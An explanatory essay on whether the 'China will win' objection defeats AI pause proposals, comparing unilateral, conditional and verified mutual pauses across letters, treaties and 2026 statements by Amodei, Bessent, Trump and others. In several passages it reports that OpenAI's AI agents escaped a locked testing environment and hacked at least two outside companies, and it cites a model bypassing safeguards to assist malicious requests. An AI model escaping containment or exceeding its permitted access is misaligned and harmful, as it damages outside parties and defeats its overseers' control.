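# Does the "China will win" objection apply to AI pause proposals? Unilateral and verified mutual pauses compared

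## The objection and the kinds of pause it can be aimed at

Activist groups and researchers have proposed pauses in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) development since 2023. Under these proposals, companies or governments would stop building more powerful AI systems, either for a set period or until someone can show that the next systems will be safe. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown too. Most of the leading companies are American and their closest competitors are Chinese, so a common objection is that if the United States stops, China will carry on and take the lead.

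The "China will win" objection is strong against some pause proposals and weak against others. If the United States pauses alone, nothing holds China back, which is what the objector fears. If the pause starts only once China has agreed to stop too, "China will win" no longer describes what would happen. The objector then needs a further claim, such as that China would refuse to sign, that it would sign and cheat, or that the United States would give up something valuable even if China complied. Any of these may be true, but they are separate claims about diplomacy, inspection and the value of being ahead, and each needs its own evidence.

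People often argue about different pauses without noticing. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a joke of this: a supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China, and the opponent keeps replying that America cannot stop alone. The opponent is a caricature, but serious writing can leave the target unclear too. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the second of two essays on slowing AI down, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took him to mean a pause by the United States or by Anthropic alone, and asked him to say outright whether he would want one that included every relevant party. (Amodei's other reasons,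 the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would apply to a pause of any kind.)

### Frontier AI, compute, pause and lead

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. The frontier moves as systems improve. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the American company OpenAI. The activist group PauseAI (2024) still used GPT-4 as the threshold a year and a half later. By 2026 ordinary customers were using systems well beyond GPT-4, so a proposal with that wording would now cover systems far below the frontier.

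Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. It matters here because it is easier to measure than capability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is. PauseAI's proposal covers any model that was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic), has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

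For this objection, a pause is a halt or a binding limit on training more capable frontier AI, since either would hold back a country that obeyed it. People would normally keep using existing systems. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, writes that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and ChatGPT would work exactly as it does today. Running a finished model is called inference. The same chips can often be used for both training and inference, so a government could order a pause by telling companies to use all their compute for inference.

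Some writers use the word "pause" more narrowly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on the compute a developer may use to train a single AI, and notes that this would not pause development, because better data and algorithms would still bring improvement. The cap is still a binding limit, and a country under it would be right to ask whether its rival was under it too.

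"Pacing", a popular term in 2026, overlaps with pausing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays, that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. A legally binding limit on the pace of AI development would still count as a pause in the sense above, unlike a company's promise to take more care.

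A pause proposal may also cover what follows the halt. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes "red-lighting", or stopping further progress, from "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe enough. He expects green-lighting to be harder to arrange between countries, since the institutions judging safety might need to see each side's algorithms. PauseAI wants both, and its proposed treaty would forbid training beyond GPT-4 unless someone can guarantee the system's safety.

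The lead is the time by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's, and American companies currently hold it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, which estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, so the true lead is probably somewhat longer.

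### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 slowdown calls

The current dispute dates from the March 2023 letter, which has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), followed that November, with further treaty proposals in 2024 and 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented evidence that AI was already speeding up AI development, and the company raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause the work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The same month more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international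 effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei's first essay came out in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that development needed to slow, while President Trump objected, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

### Who stops, what starts the pause and who checks

Three questions sort most of these proposals, and the answers can combine in almost any way.

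A pause is unilateral if one company or country stops regardless of what its rivals do. OpenAI did this on a small scale in 2026, when it halted its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. For a whole country, the simplest of the AI Futures Project's four options is a US government order that temporarily stops American companies from improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. Some people think stopping alone is a duty, a position that the blogger Scott Alexander, who disagrees, calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). His definition, quoted in thezvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, covers companies, their employees and countries, regardless of whether others keep racing.

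A mutual pause binds at least the United States and China. It is global if it binds every country able to build frontier AI. The NATO member states and China would sign Finke's agreement, and other countries would be pressured to join. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a pause agreement.

Pause proposals differ in what would trigger the pause. The 2023 letter called for a halt to begin immediately, while other proposals would wait for a danger threshold. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes an agreement, signed by at least the United States and China, to halt potentially unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come. A lab could still go ahead with a general system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was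 below, for example, 0.002% a year, a figure the Observatory takes from nuclear reactor safety. A rival's agreement can also be the trigger. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a recent round of pause protests, describes a sequence in which company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then the pause becomes international.

Both of these last designs are called conditional pauses, but a condition about danger does not by itself bind a rival. If the United States resolved to halt at the first clear warning sign, it would pause alone unless China had made the same resolution. Anthropic is in that position as a company. Amodei writes that it would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and he attaches no condition about competitors. A conditional pause rules out the case that the objector describes only if the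 condition is about the rival's conduct and the country can tell whether the rival has met it.

A reciprocal step falls between acting alone and waiting for a treaty. One side adopts a limited restraint first and continues it only if the other does the same. The AI Futures Project suggests something close to this for a legal ceiling on risk. The US government could set the ceiling at a level it could sustain without foreign help, respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, and loosen the ceiling if China sped up.

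Pauses differ in how they are verified. There may be no checks at all, a developer may declare that it has stopped and leave outsiders to decide whether to believe it, or inspectors may check. PauseAI lists many ways to verify a pause, including monitoring energy use, tracking chips, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies, though it thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with employee-like access.

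American auditors in American companies may satisfy an American regulator, but the Chinese government has little reason to trust auditors who answer to the United States, and the same is true in reverse. A verified pause is therefore a mutual pause in which each side can check the other's compliance by means both have agreed on. A breakout is a secret resumption of frontier development by one party. The checks must catch it within the response window, which is the time a complying country has to detect the breakout and restart its own development before the breakout becomes decisive.

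| Who stops | What starts it | How compliance is checked | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its own safety concerns | The company's declaration | OpenAI's halt of a few weeks in 2026, as Rodriguez describes it |
| One country | A government order | Auditors inside the companies | The simplest US option from the AI Futures Project |
| "All AI labs" | An immediate start | "Verifiable", with no method given | The 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute |
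| At least the US and China | A danger threshold | Mutual checks expected, with no method given | The conditional treaty from the Existential Risk Observatory |
| Companies, then the US and China, then other countries | Agreement at each stage | Not stated in the short summary | Krueger's sequence, in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* |
| All UN member states | A treaty | Inspections, chip tracking and energy monitoring | The global proposal from PauseAI |

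### Multilateral does not mean verified

A pause proposal can have many signatories without giving governments a way to catch cheating. The Existential Risk Observatory expects the great powers to verify one another's compliance because it would be in their interest, but a reader of the proposal on LessWrong reasonably asked, "How, exactly?" Anthropic's June 2026 suggestion had a similar gap. The company wanted the leading labs to take part and a credible way for them to show that they had slowed, but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* found the suggestion short on specifics. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes an international body to monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs, but concedes that inspectors would have trouble telling benign AI work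 from dangerous work.

Verification is also not the same as enforcement, because inspectors can find a violation that nobody can stop. Finke describes a favourable case in which the signatories hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can shut down a violator by withholding them. He then assumes the less favourable case, in which there are no such keys and a great power complies mainly because a violation would damage its reputation.

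A request is weaker still. The 2023 letter was addressed to "all AI labs", which on its face includes Chinese ones, and its signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors". But no government had signed anything, no lab was obliged to comply, and the letter did not describe how verification would work (Fortune, 2023). If only the American labs had complied, the pause would have been unilateral. The Future of Life Institute replied to people who worried about other countries catching up that six months was too short for that. This argument rests on the length of the pause, not on what China would do, so it holds only while the pause is short compared with the lead and does not apply to a pause with no end date.

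One text can also call for both kinds of pause. PauseAI asks individual countries, especially the United States, to stop now, and adds that no country can be expected to hold back for long unless the others do the same. The objection applies directly to the unilateral pause, but someone objecting to a treaty has to argue that China would stay out of it or break it, or that the United States would lose too much by keeping it.

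## The case that a pause would hand the lead to China

The "China will win" objection starts from the prediction that China won't pause. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who manages the American side of AI talks with Beijing, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the remark and recommends that he ask the Chinese directly whether they would.

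Bessent's sentence leaves several steps unstated. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. American companies lead Chinese companies in frontier AI, but not by much.
2. A pause would stop American companies from moving the frontier forward.
3. China would continue.
4. The pause would last long enough for Chinese companies to close the gap and pull ahead.
5. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the pause would prevent.

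These premises imply that the United States should not pause. But if both sides keep to a mutual pause, the premise "China would continue" is false. The fourth premise is false too, because Chinese companies that have stopped cannot pull ahead, however long the pause lasts. The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the other three premises were true.

The effect of a pause by the United States alone depends a good deal on its length. If the American lead is about seven months, Chinese companies working at their usual pace would catch up about seven months into the pause. At half that pace, they would need about fourteen months.

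The fifth premise is a comparison, so two people who agree entirely about China can still disagree about the premise. Someone who thinks the next generation of AI systems is fairly safe will expect a pause to prevent little harm, so almost any Chinese gain will seem to outweigh the benefit of pausing.

### What objectors fear from a Chinese lead

Anthropic's essay *2028*, published in May 2026, sets out the stakes, starting with surveillance. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which has limited how much they could repress. Powerful AI could remove that limit. Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and Anthropic expects frontier systems to make such surveillance cheaper and far more pervasive. China also exports surveillance technology to other autocratic governments.

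The military worry is that China could quickly turn a lead in AI into military capabilities. The Chinese armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic thinks a government that controls a model with some new ability, such as autonomous targeting, could field that ability in "weeks, not years". Its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. A lead in AI could also speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and so extend to other technologies.

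Anthropic's third concern is who sets the standards. It expects the political system that builds the most advanced AI to shape the rules for developing and using it, including safety rules. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. In a US government test it also cites, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

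Someone who takes the dangers of AI seriously can use this comparison to oppose a pause, arguing that if somebody is going to build dangerous systems, it should be the more careful developer. But the evidence only weakly supports this argument. The 94% figure measures how readily one model helps a malicious user, which is little evidence of whether a company could keep control of a much stronger system. Anthropic also competes with the companies it is criticising. And the AI agents that broke out of a test environment in July and hacked other companies belonged to OpenAI, a US company.

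Bessent described the stakes more starkly at the September event, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he also said missile defences and American military power would then count for nothing. He told the House Financial Services Committee, "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

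Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead, but it expects a continuing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. If there were a finish line, losing a few months to a pause could lose a country the race. In a continuing contest, a country that falls behind has some chance of regaining its lead, especially if it still has more chips.

High stakes can justify refusing a pause even if China would probably comply. Suppose an objector thinks that a Chinese lead would be ten times as bad as a kept pause would be good, and that a broken pause would bring no benefit. He should refuse if the chance of China continuing is above one in eleven. If he thought the harm and the benefit were equally large, he could accept any chance below one half. These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that the United States would not notice the violation and restart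 in time. A pause advocate can use the same reasoning to argue for a pause, since losing control of AI might also be irreversible. Deciding whether to pause therefore requires some estimate of how likely each disaster is, as well as how bad it would be.

### Who has made the objection, and against what

The objection dates back at least to the March 2023 open letter. The following month, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023). He wanted the industry to meet quickly and agree on guardrails instead. He also thought the worries about AI were legitimate and perhaps even understated (PYMNTS, 2023). Schmidt then chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works to strengthen American competitiveness in AI.

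The letter Schmidt was answering proposed a mutual pause, but in practice it would have been close to unilateral. Chinese companies had not yet reached the letter's GPT-4 threshold, so they could have complied fully while they caught up. Schmidt's objection to the letter was therefore fair, although the proposed pause was only six months long.

Bessent's target in September 2026 is harder to identify. Bloomberg took his remarks to be aimed at Americans upset about data centres being built near their homes. But Senator Bernie Sanders had called for an immediate pause five days earlier, and the employees' letter asking for an international effort had been circulating since July. Bessent rejects every kind of pause, but his reason applies only to a pause that China does not join. The Center for American Progress also noticed this mismatch and thought it could mean either that Chinese cooperation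 might change the American calculation or that it might make no difference.

His later conduct fits the more hopeful reading a little better. Eight days after the remark, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China in talks that weekend. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that by 10 November he was describing a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither measure is a pause, and he told the same audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

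President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay and the support for it from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, and said he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he posted that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports both statements.

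The proposal Trump was rejecting had unilateral and mutual parts. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators regardless of what anyone else did. Amodei also wanted American companies to coordinate limits on progress with companies in other democracies, which would have left China unconstrained. But his plan for a full pause depended on an agreement between governments, including authoritarian ones, and he ranked this as the hardest part to achieve. Altman also said the companies would need their government's help with "international coordination", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Trump's remark about China being happy makes sense as an objection to a slowdown in America alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that slows China as well.

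Trump later told the United Nations General Assembly, on 22 September, that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). So he opposes both kinds of pause, but his comments on China are an argument against only a unilateral one.

Other Republicans addressed narrower questions. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", and that the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate AI. Congress can directly bind only companies within American jurisdiction, so he was objecting to a unilateral measure. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to stop pretending that they needed permission.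 He was partly accusing them of worrying about lawsuits, but he still supported restraint by individual American companies without first asking what China would do.

Sanders has proposed both unilateral and mutual pauses. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) announced legislation that would stop superintelligence in the United States and direct the government to work against its development everywhere else. Ten days later, he asked Trump to negotiate a mutual treaty with President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced development (Common Dreams, *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*). The bill he unveiled on 23 September would freeze the most powerful American systems until a new federal department had its staff and had written safety rules. Both conditions are domestic, so the freeze would stay in place even if China ignored it throughout, and the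 objection therefore applies fully to the bill.

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, is unusual in attacking unilateral and mutual pauses separately. It calls an earlier Sanders bill, which would have banned new AI computing capacity in the United States, unilateral disarmament by a country already under cyberattack. It argues against a treaty by citing the record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when countries ratified that treaty, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American security guarantees, rather than the treaty, with keeping most allies from building a bomb.

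The nuclear comparison is useful evidence about whether a global AI pause could hold back countries that are not yet at the frontier. It is weaker evidence about the United States and China, which are already there, because the question for them is whether they would limit each other. The cyberattack point also needs qualifying, because a pause on training would normally let defenders keep the tools they have. They would still have to wait for better ones while any country outside the agreement improved its own.

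Anthropic's May essay is relevant to this debate because it describes the stakes, but it mainly aims to change American chip policy. The company wants tighter export controls on chips, action against "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and faster adoption of AI in democracies. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Someone could support all of them and still favour a pause that binds China. In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism for slowing AI development.

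### Three claims in one slogan

"China will win" can stand for any of three claims:

- **(a)** If the United States pauses alone, it gives up the lead.
- **(b)** No mutual pause would be agreed or kept, so any attempt at one ends as a pause by the United States alone.
- **(c)** Even a mutual pause that everyone keeps costs the leading country its advantage.

Claim (a) is the easiest to investigate. It depends on the size of the lead, the length of the pause and how fast China would advance without new American models. The evidence on speed is mixed, and some of it comes from the objectors. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, at 4% of the American company Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also says that Chinese companies have stayed close by exploiting gaps in export controls and by distilling American models on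 a large scale. On the day of Bessent's remark, three American security agencies made a similar accusation against Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others. If Chinese progress depends that heavily on American models, it would slow somewhat once there were no new ones to copy. Claim (a) would probably still hold for a long pause, but the lead would take longer to disappear than its size in months suggests.

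Claim (b) needs evidence on whether Beijing would sign and whether anyone could detect cheating in time. Beijing says it wants cooperation on AI but accuses Washington of seeking dominance. Some specialists are pessimistic. According to Common Dreams, Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, told the BBC that a deal between Washington and Beijing would be "next to impossible".

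But showing that a deal is unlikely does not show that seeking one would hand China the lead. If the United States offers to stop when China stops, and China declines, neither country pauses and the lead does not change. The failed attempt becomes a unilateral pause only if something else goes wrong. The United States might stop early as a gesture and then find it politically difficult to restart, or it might sign a deal, keep its side and discover too late that China had not. An objector who relies on claim (b) has to say which of these he expects, because a conditional offer guards against the first and inspections are meant to guard against the second. Amodei raised the second worry with CBS News, calling the question of what to do if China did not honour a slowdown the "toughest aspect" of the situation.

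Claim (c) is the only one that still applies if both countries keep to a mutual pause. Supporting it requires evidence about how much a lead is worth when nobody is allowed to extend it, and about the exact terms of the limit. For instance, a ceiling set at the current American level would let Chinese companies catch up without breaking any rule. Trump seems to hold a version of this claim. When he and Xi agreed on the incident-warning system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Times of Israel reports Amodei's argument that slowing AI that improves itself from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He was defending a slowdown, and a complete halt might give up more advantage.

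### Spending the lead too early

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI and supports international agreements, made a more careful version of claim (a) in an online exchange with Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. He was concerned more with how much room the leader has for caution along the way than with which country finishes first.

Shulman calls this room "slack". A developer that is well ahead can delay a release or stop for months to fix a safety problem and still be ahead. One with a rival a few weeks behind is under pressure to continue. A unilateral pause uses up the lead. If the United States had a seven-month lead and spent four months pausing while systems were still fairly harmless, it would have three left when it reached systems that might escape human control. It would have gained little safety from the four months and would be less able to stop when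 stopping mattered most. The race would also be closer near the end, which Shulman thinks makes a catastrophe more likely.

Anthropic's essay supports part of this. The company expects that a neck-and-neck race would push developers in both countries to release models without proper safety work and make governments reluctant to regulate.

Shulman does not object to asking for a pause if the request is for an agreement between states with enough backing to last. He compared the choice to nuclear disarmament. He favours treaties that reduce arsenals and would accept some unilateral cuts made in good faith, so long as a deterrent remained, but he would oppose NATO destroying all of its nuclear weapons at once in the hope that Russia and China would follow. He advised campaigners to be wary of intermediate goals that make success slightly more likely but leave the world much worse off if the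 larger effort fails.

In the same exchange a critic offered three ways in which a unilateral pause might not tighten the race. The other country might pull so far ahead that it had more slack than anyone had before, or it might relax and pause too, or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman thought the first two possible but unlikely. He granted some truth to the point about copying, but expected the gap to close anyway, with most of the slowing coming early, when it was less useful. (The first possibility would hardly reassure an American worried about China, since it describes a commanding Chinese lead.)

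Shulman's argument depends on what counts as "early". He explained in the exchange that some of his earlier comments were about the March 2023 letter, which appeared when GPT-4 was the most capable system available to the public. A pause then would have used up time long before the danger he had in mind. By September 2026, Amodei was citing the July cyberattack and AI's growing ability to build its successors as reasons to slow down immediately. Someone who accepts Shulman's reasoning and also thinks the dangerous period has begun could conclude that the United States should use its lead now. Saving the lead, as Shulman recommends, is worthwhile only if the country is willing to use it at some point.

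The lead may also help the United States in negotiations. In May 2026 Bessent said it was of the utmost importance that the United States stay ahead, and that the American lead was the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails at all (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Anthropic likewise thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed while the American advantage is large. If they are right, the United States would give up some of its bargaining power by pausing alone. This is a reason to negotiate while ahead, but not a reason to refuse a mutual pause once China is ready to accept one.

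### Belrose's argument against national and global pauses

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 against both unilateral and global pauses. She thought governments were very unlikely to achieve a global pause, and expected it to do more harm than good even if they did. Either claim would be enough to support her conclusion, so a pause advocate has to answer both.

Belrose doubted a global pause because countries would have an incentive to defect. Each could make large economic and military gains from AI by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. Governments might hold back if all of them believed that AI was extremely hard to make safe, but she did not expect to persuade every government of that, especially within a few years. She rejected the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent because general-purpose AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons. A pause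 by the leading countries would also give other countries a new reason to invest in AI.

She therefore thought that campaigners would end up with a pause in one or more Western countries. Researchers who cared least about safety would move abroad or work remotely for foreign companies, and illegal labs at home would rent computers in countries that had not paused. Governments outside the pause would spend heavily to get ahead while they could. Their progress would limit how long the pause could last, because the pausing countries would have to restart or be overtaken. Some countries might be tempted to go to war before their rivals advanced too far. This argument explains how claim (b) would come about, and adds a danger missing from the slogan, that less careful people would take over the work.

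The prediction depends on campaigners accepting a national pause when they cannot get a global one. That is plausible for a movement like PauseAI, which asks individual countries to stop now. A treaty that took effect only after both the United States and China ratified it would produce no pause if either refused. Belrose's point about secret violations would still apply to such a treaty.

The second half of Belrose's case would apply even if the United States and China both wanted a pause and kept to it. To enforce a global ban, governments would need international institutions powerful enough to police computing everywhere, and she thought such institutions would raise the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny.

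She had two further technical worries, both of which apply to any pause, national or global. First, safety researchers learn by testing their methods on capable models, and a pause would confine them to the models that already exist. Second, chips would keep improving unless the pause covered hardware too. She assumed that the computing power available for a given price would double every two and a half years, a sixteenfold increase in a decade. If the pause then ended all at once, developers could use the accumulated gains immediately, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its faults.

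The worry about research is weaker than it was in 2023, when Belrose objected to a pause at the level of GPT-4. A pause that began in late 2026 would leave researchers with far stronger models to study. The hardware worry is as serious as before for any proposal that limits training but not chip production. A treaty could reduce it by limiting chips too, but that would require inspections of chip factories, which Belrose would count as more of the policing she feared.

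## What pause proposals ask for, text by text

Pause advocates often reply that the "China will win" objection attacks a proposal they never made. Scott Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (March 2026) contains the sharpest version of this reply. In it, an exasperated supporter of a pause says, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" and quotes three well-known advocates of an international halt: the group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Krueger. The supporter adds that anyone who believes campaigners are demanding a unilateral pause has a responsibility to name them, and promises to criticise any such campaigners just as hard.

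By then the supporter has tried to find out whether his opponent has other worries, such as that China would refuse to agree or would sign and then cheat, or that a pause would sacrifice the benefits of AI or take away the chatbots people already use. He has a reply to each. To guard against cheating, he proposes that each country monitor the other's data centres, which he thinks would be less intrusive than past nuclear monitoring. To keep the benefits, he suggests the two governments agree on a red line that would start the pause and green lines that would end it. He concedes that China might not agree and would be glad to argue about that.

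An advocate can hope that every country stops and still sign a text that would stop only some of them, so quoting advocates doesn't show what their proposals would do. To test Alexander's claim, a reader has to check who would have to stop under each text, whether it names China, how anyone would verify compliance, and what would happen if a country refused. The provision for refusal matters most, because a government that adopts a proposal without one could end up pausing alone.

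### Calls that name no country

The Future of Life Institute addressed its March 2023 letter to AI labs, and the text mentions neither China nor any other country. Its only provision for refusal is that, if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". That moratorium would be mutual if governments acted together. But if American labs refused to pause, the US government could also have imposed a moratorium alone, since nothing in the letter required it to wait for China.

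The signatories came closest to proposing a verification method when they asked for oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power. They listed this among the institutions that developers and policymakers should begin building during the pause, so the tracking would probably have come too late to verify the pause itself. They also asked for outside auditors, but only to examine the safety rules for future systems, and they gave nobody the job of confirming that the labs had stopped.

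The institute answered worries about other countries by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. But the letter asked for "at least" six months, and in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the staff conceded that the governance work they hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". If the pause had lasted until that work was done, the institute could no longer have defended it as short. The staff may have expected the labs to resume once they had agreed on shared safety rules, leaving governments to finish the rest. They also argued that nobody "wins" by developing a powerful system that may be uncontrollable. That argument applies to a pause of any length, but it would persuade only people who already accept that the next systems might be uncontrollable.

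The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and strong public support. Signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute now counts more than 134,000 signatures.

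The statement is so short that it can attract people who agree on little else, but it doesn't say who would do the prohibiting. If every government banned superintelligence, China could not win by building it. If only the US Congress passed a ban, it would last until scientists and the public were satisfied, and neither condition has anything to do with China. Signatories could fairly say that they obviously meant a worldwide ban, since the dangers listed above the statement include human extinction, which a ban in one country would not prevent. An objector could fairly answer that a legislature can only write laws for its own country, and ask whether the signatories would still want the law if China had refused to pass one.

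The statement is also unclear about how much AI development it would prohibit. On a narrow reading, a company could keep training stronger models for some time while denying that any of them was superintelligent or that it was trying to build superintelligence. Even a unilateral American ban would then do little to reduce the United States' lead at first. If the statement forbids any work towards superintelligence, however, it would amount to a pause on frontier development.

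Similar wording appeared in September 2026 in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). It urges all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. "Mutually" here refers to companies, so if every American lab joined and no Chinese lab did, the framework would be mutual among its members and independently verified but would slow down only one country. The letter presents the framework as a stopgap alongside state, federal and international action, because AI is likely to move faster than governments.

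### Calls for a treaty that China signs

Alexander's quotation from PauseAI comes from the answer to "If we Pause, what about China?" in the group's *FAQ*. PauseAI says there that it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also need to sign. It adds that China should want such a treaty if the treaty guarantees that other nations will stop and has strong enough enforcement. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that the pause has to be international because no single company or country is likely to pause when the first company to develop a powerful new AI can make a great deal of money and the first country can gain a great deal of power. The group cites the treaties against blinding laser weapons and against CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that governments can ban a technology.

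In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI wanted governments to use the international AI safety summits to agree on a treaty that all members of the United Nations would sign. By February 2025, PauseAI had lost confidence in the summits, which had produced nothing legally binding, and it asked for a new treaty process that would be fast and that no single country could veto. PauseAI says the involvement of both the United States and China "is crucial".

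A treaty that needs every UN member's signature lets any of them block it, including countries with little or no AI industry. Under the later wording, a small country could stay out without stopping the others, but China's involvement is crucial, and the proposal offers no fallback if it declines. This gap is less serious than it may seem, because a treaty binds nobody if the negotiations fail.

Under both versions, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models. A third party's record of the PauseAI site from April 2026 adds that, after the pause, a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system even if it was safe, and could object to the instructions or values its developers had given it. A country that is behind has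 reason to want a power like this, because without one it might be agreeing to wait while its rival prepared to deploy first.

So far the texts support Alexander. But "primarily" does not mean "only", and the 2024 and 2025 versions of the proposal both advise individual countries to pause now. The group's charter, dated 26 March (PauseAI 2026), is less specific. It calls for a pause on the most powerful systems "until binding international safety standards are in place", which specifies when the pause would end but not who would start it. Either a treaty or an American pause that lasted until other countries accepted the standards would satisfy it. Alexander quoted the group accurately, but an objector could also accurately quote its advice to individual countries.

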